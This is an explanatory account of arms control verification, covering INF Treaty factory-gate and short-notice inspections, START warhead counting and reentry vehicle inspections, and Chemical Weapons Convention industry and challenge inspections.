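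At a former SS-20 base that now housed SS-25s, the team could also measure the neutrons coming through each missile canister. American inspectors had taken reference readings from both types of missile in 1989. If a reading was more than 50 percent above or below the SS-25 reference, the host had to open the canister. Even if every reading was normal, the inspectors could choose one canister for the host to open.

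The host had more warning of these visits than the nine-hour deadline suggests. In the example, the Soviets learn at 06:00 on Monday that a team is coming to Moscow, where it could choose any of 72 sites. They cannot prepare all 72, but if they were cheating they would know which site had the illegal missiles and could start emptying it at once, 29 hours before the team had to be there. They would have to do this every time a team announced itself, up to 20 times a year, and each time, as with the open displays, a satellite might photograph the missiles on the road. Short-notice inspections were therefore better at making it troublesome to hide missiles at a listed site than at catching them there.

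### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20s at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and it still assembled SS-25s there. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The treaty allowed only one stage to be similar. According to Harahan, the missiles differed mainly above the first stage. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

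Satellites could not detect the 20-centimetre difference between an SS-20 and an SS-25 inside a closed canister. If the Soviets had kept building SS-20s and sent them to SS-25 bases, the Americans could have caught them only by checking canisters one at a time across the country. Every missile had to pass through the factory gate, however, so the treaty allowed each side to station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants. The inspectors could walk the fence and check the exits but could not go in.

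Before a shipment reached the gate, the Soviets had to declare it if it was large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle, and they let through those that were too small or too light. If the Soviets said a larger vehicle carried no missile, the inspectors looked inside, and the plant had to show that any large container held no missile. If the vehicle did carry a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray its contents. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

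In return, the Soviets got a post outside a Hercules company plant at Magna, Utah. The plant had stopped making Pershing II rocket motors in June 1987, so there was much less to find. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out every week. Those that might hold a Pershing II first stage had to leave by a single road, where Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. In 1989 the two governments cut the length threshold to 3.25 metres. The wider Hercules works also made motors for the MX and Trident missiles, which the INF Treaty did not cover, and the company trained its employees in security before the inspectors arrived.

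Each side expected equal treatment, so a problem at one post could cause trouble at the other. The American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Utah to see how the Soviets were living there. The United States built the Soviet team a $1.6 million housing complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, which the treaty required the Soviets to pay for. Soviet engineers built three dormitories and an office block at Votkinsk.

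### The X-ray dispute

The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was meant to measure the length of a missile's second stage through the canister, but it was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. Until then, the inspectors relied on outside measurements and the eight canister openings a year.

If 80 missiles left Votkinsk in a year and five were SS-20s in SS-25 canisters, inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. A working scanner that imaged every missile would in principle detect all five.

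In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the scanner's safety procedures, the rules for operating it jointly and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. The tapes posed a security risk because an image showing that a missile is not an SS-20 may also show how an SS-25 is built, and the Americans could take a tape back to their weapons designers. The American commander, Roy Peterson, replied that the two governments had approved the machine in an agreement the previous December.

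On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the railcar sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while officials in both capitals argued. On the evening of 9 March the Soviets moved it out unscanned, and two more missiles left the same day. The Americans looked inside the first canister and checked the other two railcars by hand.

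James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of March. The Soviets probably weren't hiding SS-20s, since they had let the Americans open the first canister. The dispute seems to have been about what else the scanner might reveal, and technicians had to settle it at the site.

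### Results and costs

By the end of May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. Each side had used all 60 of the short-notice inspections available in the first three years, and none had lasted more than 24 hours. By mid-1992 there had been more than 850 inspections of all types.

Before the INF inspections began, American officials estimated that they would take up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. That was many times what the United States later expected to spend on CFE inspections, though the INF estimate also covered setting up a new agency with offices from Washington to Tokyo. Much of the expense came from distance. In January 1989 alone, the US Air Force flew ten cargo flights to the large city nearest Votkinsk. The agency also hired a contractor, under an initial $1.8 million contract,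 to supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors at Votkinsk.

### What the inspectors could not see

In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type of missile the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Moscow said it had transferred them before it signed the treaty and so did not have to list them. American inspectors had visited listed Soviet bases in East Germany without learning of these missiles, which belonged to the East German army. A right to inspect any site might have exposed them, if American intelligence had first suspected where to look.

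After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its part in the inspections. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's International Information Programs, but the ban itself had no end date. After inspections ended, each side relied on its own intelligence to check compliance.

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, but it did not publicly identify the missile for more than three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records that American officials eventually named it as the 9M729 and distinguished it from the R-500, another Russian cruise missile.

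Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the accusation that Russia had violated the treaty in November 2018. The treaty allowed either side to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could look legal on its own, but the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out, not the distance it flew in a particular test. If Coats was right, the two sets of flights together showed that the 9M729 was banned.

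Russia denied this and said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. The United States and its main allies stayed away, arguing that viewing a parked missile could not establish its range. They were right, because a cruise missile's range depends mainly on the engine and fuel inside it. INF inspectors would have had the same difficulty, since they could examine a treaty missile only from the outside.

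Extending the inspections would probably not have exposed the 9M729. American officials dated its development to the mid-2000s, after the inspections had ended, but those inspections had covered only listed sites and exempted missile factories from short-notice visits. The inspection post at Votkinsk watched for ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles like the 9M729. The "anywhere, anytime" inspections that Washington had abandoned in 1987 would have helped more, because inspectors could have visited a suspected factory or unit and counted launchers, but they would still have needed the right to look inside the missile. Washington described a series of test flights, which suggests that its evidence came from its own sensors and other intelligence. It never published the data, so outsiders had to trust either its account or Moscow's.

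Russia claimed in turn that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which Washington denied. On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2019 update. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, using a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges unless the United States did so first, but abandoned that promise in August 2025.

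## START and the counting of warheads

From June 1991, any SS-20 an inspector found was illegal. START, which President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, was harder to check because it let both sides keep thousands of long-range nuclear weapons in service, up to a numerical limit. Inspectors therefore had to enter bases where crews were on duty with armed missiles and count the weapons there.

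Seven years after the treaty took effect, each side could have at most 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 6,000 warheads in total. At most 4,900 of these warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and at most 1,100 on mobile missiles.

### A fixed number for each type

A long-range missile carries each warhead inside a reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it on the way down through the atmosphere. START counted each reentry vehicle as one warhead. The two governments agreed on a number for each existing type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many warheads, so nobody had to add up the cones on every missile. The number for the Trident II, an American submarine missile, was eight. The treaty also allowed 154 "heavy" ICBMs with 1,540 warheads, or ten each.

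START extended SALT II's method of classifying missiles by type, with each type assigned a number of warheads. It also prohibited deploying a missile with more warheads than its assigned number and let inspectors check. A missile with fewer warheads still counted at the full number.

START counted a new type of missile as carrying the highest number of reentry vehicles it had released, or rehearsed releasing, in any flight test. That rule alone would have let a state test a powerful missile with one warhead and add others later. For most new types, the U.S. State Department's treaty text therefore sets a minimum based on 40 per cent of the throw-weight. If a missile can lift 2,150 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 200 kilograms, 40 per cent is 860 kilograms, enough for 4.3 reentry vehicles. The missile counts as carrying at least four, even if it has only flown with one.

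A state could lower the number of warheads counted for some existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in all. If it removed more than two from each missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, so that it could not easily put the warheads back. All ICBMs of one type at the same base had to count as carrying the same number of warheads, so inspectors there had one figure to check for each type.

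The rules for bombers were much looser. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry 20 missiles. Fully loaded, those 150 bombers would have carried 3,000 missiles, but START would have counted only 1,500 warheads. A bomber equipped only with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. The limit of 6,000 applied to warheads as counted under these rules, so either side could have had considerably more without violating it.

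### Twelve kinds of inspection

START provided for nine kinds of inspection and three kinds of exhibition, at which each side showed the other its weapons. The INF Treaty had introduced monitoring of factory gates, and START continued it.

| Inspection | What it checked | When or how often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The opening lists of weapons | From about March to June 1995 |
| Data update | Later changes to the lists | 15 a year |
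| New facility | Sites added to the lists | Within 60 days of notification |
| Suspect-site | That nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles | Each one used up a data update inspection |
| Reentry vehicle | That a missile had no more warheads than its assigned number | 10 a year |
| Post-dispersal | The number of mobile launchers after an exercise | At up to 40 per cent of the bases involved, and at least one |
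| Conversion or elimination | The rebuilding or destruction of weapons | As the work took place |
| Close-out | That a site had closed | Within 60 days of notification |
| Formerly declared facility | That a closed site was not back in use | After the site had left the lists |
| Exhibitions | The dimensions and distinguishing features of weapons | For each type and variant |

According to the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a team carrying out any of the first six types of inspection, or visiting a formerly declared facility, had to give 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country. It usually named the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the team there, or 24 hours for a data update inspection at a base for road-mobile missiles, where the launchers had to return first. For the other inspections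 and the exhibitions, the team gave 72 hours' notice and named the site in advance.

The suspect-site inspections covered only listed facilities, such as plants that made missiles at least as large as a mobile ICBM. A government that suspected any other building could only ask to see it. This was far less than the "anytime, anywhere" access that American officials were still talking about in 1988.

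### How to count warheads without seeing them

The reentry vehicle inspection was the most delicate, because the inspectors had to look at the front of a working nuclear missile without learning how the warheads were built. The example below follows an American team to an imaginary Russian base with 60 silos, each holding an SS-19. Each SS-19 counts as six warheads, so the base counts as 360.

Within an hour of hearing the name of the base, the Russians must stop all work that could change a count. They may not open a closed silo or begin removing the front section of a missile, except in an emergency. When the team arrives, its escorts hand over a diagram of the silos, and after the briefings the team leader chooses a silo in writing. The Russians then have up to eight hours to take the team there.

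If the escorts say the chosen silo is empty, the leader picks another and can send up to four inspectors to check that the first is empty. If they find a missile in it, they can inspect that missile too, without using another visit from the quota.

The US State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* describes the next steps. The inspectors stand within 50 metres of the silo and watch its rim from the moment the door opens. They check that the crane and the transport vehicle contain no reentry vehicles, before and after use. If the crew detaches the front section inside the silo, two inspectors can look into the silo for up to a minute after the crew lifts the section out, to check that nothing remains attached to the missile. The team then follows the transport vehicle to a viewing room without losing sight of it.

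The inspectors search the room and then guard or seal the exits. Behind closed doors, the Russians remove the shroud, the outer nose of the missile, and put covers over the reentry vehicles. The inspectors can examine these covers beforehand and measure any hard ones. They then have 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away. Finally, they search the room again, including the space under the shroud.

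The host can work out of sight because the inspectors control everything around the room. No reentry vehicle was loose in the room before or after the work, and none left during it, so every reentry vehicle that was on the missile in the silo must still be under the covers.

If the inspectors see six covered cones, the count matches the declaration. Four cones are also acceptable, because the inspection checks only that there are no more than six, and the base is still counted as having 360 warheads. If there is a seventh object, the escorts may say that it is a decoy or a piece of equipment, but they must then satisfy the inspectors that it is. If they fail, the object is an anomaly. The inspectors can have it photographed, with one print for each side, and the dispute goes into the inspection report and then to the treaty's joint commission.

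Ten inspections a year could detect large-scale cheating but would probably miss small-scale cheating. If Russia had 1,000 deployed missiles and secretly put two extra warheads on 150 of them, it would gain 300 warheads, or 5 per cent of the treaty limit. Ten random inspections a year would have about an 80 per cent chance of reaching at least one altered missile in the first year and 96 per cent over two years. If Russia altered only ten missiles, the chance in the first year would be about 10 per cent, but it would gain only 20 warheads. In either case, the treaty barred Russia from flight-testing the missiles with the extra warheads.

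As under the INF Treaty, a cheating country would have at least 20 hours' warning before the inspection team named a base, but that would hardly be enough time to open and unload 150 silos.

### Serial numbers for mobile missiles

Mobile missiles, unlike those in silos, can be moved between bases, so inspectors could learn little about the total number from a correct count at one base. START therefore required every ICBM built for mobile launchers to carry the unique identifier mentioned earlier, and inspectors could read it on any such missile that was not in a silo.

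Suppose Russia lists nine missiles at a base, numbered 201 to 209. If inspectors find nine missiles there but one is number 350, which Russia has never declared, they have found an illegal missile that a simple count would have missed. Copying a legal number onto an illegal missile would be risky too, because inspectors might read the same number at two bases. When a side destroyed a missile, it could strike that number off the list, and the number should never appear again.

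The United States also marked some missiles that did not need identifiers. Its Minuteman II and Minuteman III had the same first stage, but only the Minuteman III carried several warheads. According to the US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents*, the United States put a permanent decal with the numeral II or III on the end of each motor so that inspectors could tell which missile they were counting.

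### What each side wanted to hide

The exemptions suggest which secrets worried the two governments. Inspectors could not examine bombers of a type that had never flight-tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile, which protected the B-2, the new American stealth bomber. At bases with only such bombers, inspectors could enter just the weapons storage areas.

The Soviet Union, which relied far more on mobile missiles, mainly wanted to hide their locations. If an emergency kept a launcher from returning to base for an inspection, the host could either give its coordinates or drive the inspectors to it. START guaranteed access in ordinary times, but in a crisis either side could disperse its forces and suspend inspections until the dispersal ended.

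Both sides worried about spies, but the host could object only to people it had expelled or convicted, or who were under indictment on its territory. It instead controlled inspectors' movements and let them speak to base personnel only through their escorts. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's consent.

It is unclear whether either side lost more secrets than it gained. The Office of Technology Assessment had sought an analysis of this question for on-site inspections generally but could not obtain one, and Krass doubted that one existed, since there is no common measure for the gains and losses.

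### The Trident covers

Questions about compliance went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met whenever either side asked. Much of its work was routine. For instance, it delayed the start of the baseline inspections and settled where the freeze on movements applied in the waters around a submarine base. It reached at least 45 agreements in all.

The dispute over the Trident II was more serious. The Americans hid the missile's front section under a hard cover, which was legal only if it did not hamper inspectors in confirming that the missile had no more than eight reentry vehicles. In February 2005 the United States gave a demonstration at its submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, to resolve concerns about the covers. The US State Department's *Unclassified Attachment to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement* (2005) sets out the settlement the commission reached that November.

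After viewing the covered front section, two pairs of inspectors would each watch the base's staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. Each reading had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, which was 23 centimetres for one configuration of the missile and 24 for the other. If both readings passed, the inspectors would put an asterisk in the column where they normally wrote the confirmed number of warheads, with a note saying that they had "indirectly confirmed" that there were no more than eight.

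The measurement showed that the cover sat on the missile as it had at Kings Bay. It did not count the warheads, so the inspectors still had to rely on the demonstration and on an American promise, repeated in the same statement, never to exceed eight during the treaty's term. The compromise protected the design of the front section but left inspectors less certain of the number.

American officials similarly complained that some Russian covers were too large for inspectors to be sure how many warheads were underneath. The commission had still not settled some long-standing questions when the treaty expired.

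### Why both sides accepted it

The INF Treaty had given both governments three years of practice, and START reused many of its rules, including the notice periods and the teams of ten. The end of the Cold War also reduced the political risk. The Soviet Union collapsed less than five months after signing START, so its collapse cannot explain why Moscow agreed to open its bases.

The Soviet collapse delayed the treaty because it left Soviet long-range weapons in four countries. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia as parties and promised to give up nuclear weapons. *A Guide to the Nuclear Arms Control Treaties* (Thomson, 1999) traces the five separate ratifications. Ukraine's hesitation held up the last steps, and START took effect only on 5 December 1994.

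By then the United States was helping to pay for destroying the weapons its inspectors would watch. Congress had approved the first money in late 1991, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Krass notes that Belarus and Ukraine were struggling to eliminate what departing Russian forces had left behind. The aid gave these governments a practical reason to cooperate that the Soviet Union had not needed in 1987.

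### Fifteen years of inspections

Over the treaty's 15 years, the quotas allowed each side up to 375 data update and reentry vehicle inspections. By American counts, the United States carried out more than 600 inspections of all kinds and Russia more than 400, probably because the former Soviet republics had more sites to visit and more weapons to destroy.

The host paid for the inspectors' food, lodging and transport, and much of their equipment was simple. For most inspections an American team could bring five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones, according to the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Krass, writing in 1996, when START inspections had just begun, found that on-site inspection had consistently been cheaper than predicted. There was general enthusiasm for inspection, except for the permanent posts at factory gates,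 whose cost had come to look high for what they revealed.

By the late 2000s both governments wanted a simpler, cheaper system that interfered less with their forces, according to Woolf. START expired on 5 December 2009. A few weeks earlier, Senator Jon Kyl, who would vote against its successor, warned that the United States was about to lose "a significant source of information" about Russian nuclear forces.

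## Chemical industry inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under START, inspectors visited military bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect on 29 April 1997, also allows inspections of commercial factories, most of which have never made a weapon. The treaty bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its inspectors may not take instructions from any state, whereas START inspectors worked for the rival government.

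### Why the ban reaches private companies

Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses, so a simple list of banned poisons would not have worked. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Ink makers use thiodiglycol, which is also used to make mustard gas. The CWC treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and in amounts that fit that purpose. The same rule covers precursors, meaning any reactant used at any stage of making a toxic chemical, according to the definitions reproduced by India's National Authority CWC.

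This definition also covers poisons the negotiators never thought of. In February 2026 five European governments announced that they had found epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise, in samples from the body of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They concluded that it had poisoned him. The head of the OPCW replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

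Inspectors can check whether a factory makes the chemicals its government has declared, in the declared amounts, and whether those chemicals went where the records say. They can't tell what a chemical is for by looking at a tank, so the treaty has to give them access to private companies and their books.

### Three schedules and a fourth class of plant

The treaty groups the most closely monitored chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no commercial use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

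A fourth class covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals on none of the lists, because some could switch to making weapons. Among these, the treaty focuses most on plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents. The table gives the main rules from the official text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Class | Yearly amount that a state must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
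|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost any production, but not laboratories making less than 100 grams for research or medicine | Any declared facility | 24 hours before the team enters the country, or 72 for the first visit | Depends on the facility |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours |
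| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |
| Other plants | More than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |

The inspection rules for Schedule 2 chemicals cover companies that process or consume them as well as those that produce them, so an ink factory that uses thiodiglycol but never produces it may still receive inspectors. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the rules cover only producers.

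No site in the last three classes can receive more than two routine inspections a year. Each country also has a combined annual limit for Schedule 3 and other plants, equal to three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites could therefore receive four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 could receive only 20, or one for every 50. If the OPCW chose sites purely at random and used the whole allowance, a given site would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one inspection over five years in the first country but only about 10 per cent in the second.

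The selection is random but weighted to spread inspections fairly around the world and make riskier plants more likely to be chosen. Because of the ceiling on inspections per country, however, the countries with the most chemical plants face the least scrutiny per plant. Without the ceiling, companies in those countries would have borne most of the inspections.

### A routine inspection of one plant

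Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink makers. The OPCW can inspect the site because this is above the chemical's 10-tonne threshold. The government has already declared the plant's output last year, its expected output this year, and the types of customers it sells to.

The OPCW decides how often to visit by weighing the chemical's risk, the plant's equipment and the results of earlier inspections. It must choose dates that nobody can predict. Inspectors can arrive at the plant 48 hours after the OPCW notifies the government. Plant staff then brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules.

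During the tour, the inspectors follow the chemical through the plant, from where the raw materials arrive, along the pipes to the reaction vessels, and on to the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They can examine the vessels from the outside and interview employees, with a government representative present. They may not operate anything, so if they want to see a pump running, they have to ask the staff to start it.

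Inspectors then check the records. Suppose the plant had 6 tonnes in stock at the start of the year, made 40 and had 4 left at the end, so 42 tonnes must have gone somewhere. If the invoices account for only 35, the company has to explain what happened to the other 7 tonnes, which could make several tonnes of mustard gas. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a spoiled batch, but the waste records should then show it. To hide a diversion, the company would have to falsify its production logs, invoices and waste records so that they all agreed.

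The inspectors can also ask for samples to check for undeclared chemicals from the schedules. Employees normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the company can keep a portion of each. The inspectors analyse them on site where possible. If they need to send a sample away, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must test it.

Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team gives the government's representative its preliminary findings in writing, and both sides sign them. The final report follows within ten days. It goes to the government for comment and then to the OPCW's Director-General, who has to ask the government about anything uncertain. If the answers do not settle the matter, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The inspectors do the monitoring, and governments decide whether a state has broken the treaty.

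Visits to Schedule 3 and other plants are much lighter. Inspectors give five days' notice, stay for a day, and see the company's records only if the host agrees that this would help. The host can also refuse to let them send samples to an outside laboratory.

### Managed access and company secrets

A company with no chemical weapons may worry most that an inspection will reveal its production methods to competitors. The treaty addresses this mainly through managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets.

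Suppose the inspectors ask about a pipe running from the thiodiglycol plant to the next building, where the company makes a new drug ingredient. Many sites have an agreement with the OPCW that settles such questions in advance. If this one doesn't, the company can put away papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It can insist that sample tests check only for chemicals on the Convention's schedules, so that the drug's composition stays secret. In exceptional cases it can admit just one inspector.

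In return, the host has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent. It might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Here it could cover the control panels and let one inspector trace the pipe. If the pipe carries steam, the inspectors can confirm that without learning how the company makes the drug.

On a large site, the host can also ask the inspectors to choose a share of the buildings at random. If the site had 40 buildings and the share were 25 per cent, they would enter ten. If only one building contained illegal work, they would have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If the work needed four buildings, the chance of choosing at least one would be 70 per cent. The method is therefore better at finding a large production line than a single laboratory.

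The treaty's Confidentiality Annex limits what inspectors can take with them. They may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance. A government can mark anything it hands over as confidential, and the OPCW has to store data, as far as possible, without identifying the plant. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the OPCW, and their duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. India's National Authority CWC also requires the officers who escort inspectors to protect the company's confidential information.

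The main gap is compensation. If an inspector leaks a secret, the OPCW can discipline the inspector and waive their immunity from prosecution, but the organisation itself is not liable under the treaty. A company that lost a valuable formula would have to seek compensation from the inspector or its own government.

### How the industry came to accept inspection

Chemical companies played a large part in designing these rules. American, European and Japanese trade associations advised the negotiators in Geneva, and in September 1989 Australia brought governments and companies from more than 60 countries together in Canberra. Governments also held trial inspections at commercial plants, which showed where the draft rules would disrupt production or expose secrets. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the Hercules company had to prepare for Soviet inspectors after the two governments had settled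 the terms.

The companies cooperated partly because they wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and, if inspection was coming, preferred rules that also applied to their foreign competitors. The thresholds exempted the smallest producers, and the exclusion of plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives exempted whole branches of the industry.

The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members could transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and from April 2000 they could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. They could sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a certificate stating who would use them and for what. As the US Senate debated the treaty in early 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, estimated that staying out could cost its member companies up to $600 million a year in sales.

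The estimate came from an interested party, but the threat was real, and it gave business a reason to lobby for arms control. The penalties alone can't explain the industry's support, because companies had been helping with the draft for years before anyone knew which countries would stay out. The penalties probably mattered more in the final vote, when the choice was between joining and being shut out of part of the market.

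### The conditions set by the United States

The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, and attached 28 conditions. One prohibits sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Another requires the authorities to get a search warrant if a company refuses to admit inspectors, and the warrant for a challenge inspection must be based on probable cause. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse any inspection if he decides it may threaten national security.

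The warrant rule does not conflict much with the CWC, which lets a host consider its constitutional rules on property and searches during a challenge inspection. The rule also addresses the legal problem that American contractors raised during the INF talks. The sample ban is harder to defend. American laboratories approved by the OPCW can test the samples, but other governments must then trust the host's laboratories with the most important evidence. The CWC lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories if they think it necessary, and at Schedule 2 sites they do not need the host's consent.

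The US president's power to refuse inspections contradicts the treaty most directly, because every member has to permit challenge inspections. No president has had to use this power against a challenge inspection, but any government facing an unwelcome inspection can cite it as an American precedent.

### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

In Geneva in April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty with an "anywhere, anytime" inspection rule. A state would have to open any military site, and any other site its government owned or controlled, within 24 hours of a request. The Soviet Union objected that the rule would expose far more of its economy than of America's, because the state owned almost all Soviet industry. Some of the rule's American supporters probably counted on the Soviets refusing it, as they did with the later INF demand.

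In August 1987 Moscow accepted mandatory challenge inspections for chemical weapons, the same month that Washington abandoned its similar demand in the INF talks. The same worry, that inspections would expose unrelated secret sites, now affected the chemical talks. Britain had begun holding practice challenge inspections at its own military bases, and concluded that a host could usually satisfy inspectors while protecting its other secrets. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed rules giving the host more time and more control over what inspectors saw. The treaty that negotiators finished in Geneva in September 1992 broadly followed their proposal.

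Any member can still request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether declared or not. It has to give the location, the suspected violation and the information behind its suspicion. The host has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the grounds that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never taken effect, instead requires a vote in favour before an inspection can go ahead, so a reluctant majority could prevent one by doing nothing.

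The deadlines for an undeclared site come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Landing | The host receives the team's mandate and can accept the proposed perimeter or suggest another |
| 12 hours after landing | The host must have begun recording vehicles leaving the site |
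| 24 hours after landing | The two sides must stop negotiating the perimeter at the point of entry |
| 36 hours after landing | The host must have brought the team to the perimeter, where the inspectors start watching the exits |
| 108 hours after landing | The host must have let the inspectors into the site |

The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The team cannot include nationals of the accusing or accused state, but the accusing state may send an observer if the accused state agrees.

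The perimeter is the line around the area to be inspected. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must include the whole requested area, so the host cannot leave out a building it wants to hide. A dispute can still delay the inspectors, but if the two sides have not agreed 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's line becomes final. While they wait, the inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, and can ask to inspect departing lorries. They cannot search people or private cars.

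A host that was cheating would therefore have at least five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors into the site. It would have at least 24 hours before it had to record departures, and 48 hours before inspectors had to be at the exits. Five days would be enough to move an illegal missile, but a chemical plant is harder to clean. Traces of a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products can stay in concrete, pipes and soil for years. In 2025 an OPCW sample from an undeclared Syrian site still contained both. The delay is more dangerous where a host has only shells or containers to remove.

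The 1984 draft gave inspectors fast, compulsory access, but mainly to government property. The final rules allow slower access and let the host hide more, but they cover private property everywhere. Managed access also made this wider access acceptable to governments with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called challenge inspection the treaty's most significant aspect (Gade 2013). No state has requested one, although the United States has publicly accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the treaty.

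Requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. It has to reveal some of its intelligence, and the host then has several days to act on the warning. If the inspectors find nothing, the host can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The Executive Council can also decide that the accuser abused its right and consider making it pay some of the cost. Krass worried in 1985 that an innocent host might look guilty by refusing a visit. Under the CWC the accuser may have more reason to worry, because a host can admit the team, restrict what it sees and look cooperative. The inspectors must report how much access they received, however, so heavy restrictions would be on record.

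Retaliation is another concern, since any member can request an inspection in return. As milder options, governments can demand an explanation, which the other state must provide within ten days, or ask the OPCW for technical help on their own territory. Ukraine has chosen the second, which does not require an inspection in the state it accused. The OPCW has made three such visits and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans in warfare.

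Allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war also led only to letters and talks. In March 2026 the Director-General said that the OPCW had not received a sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that it had no authority to act on its own initiative in such a case.

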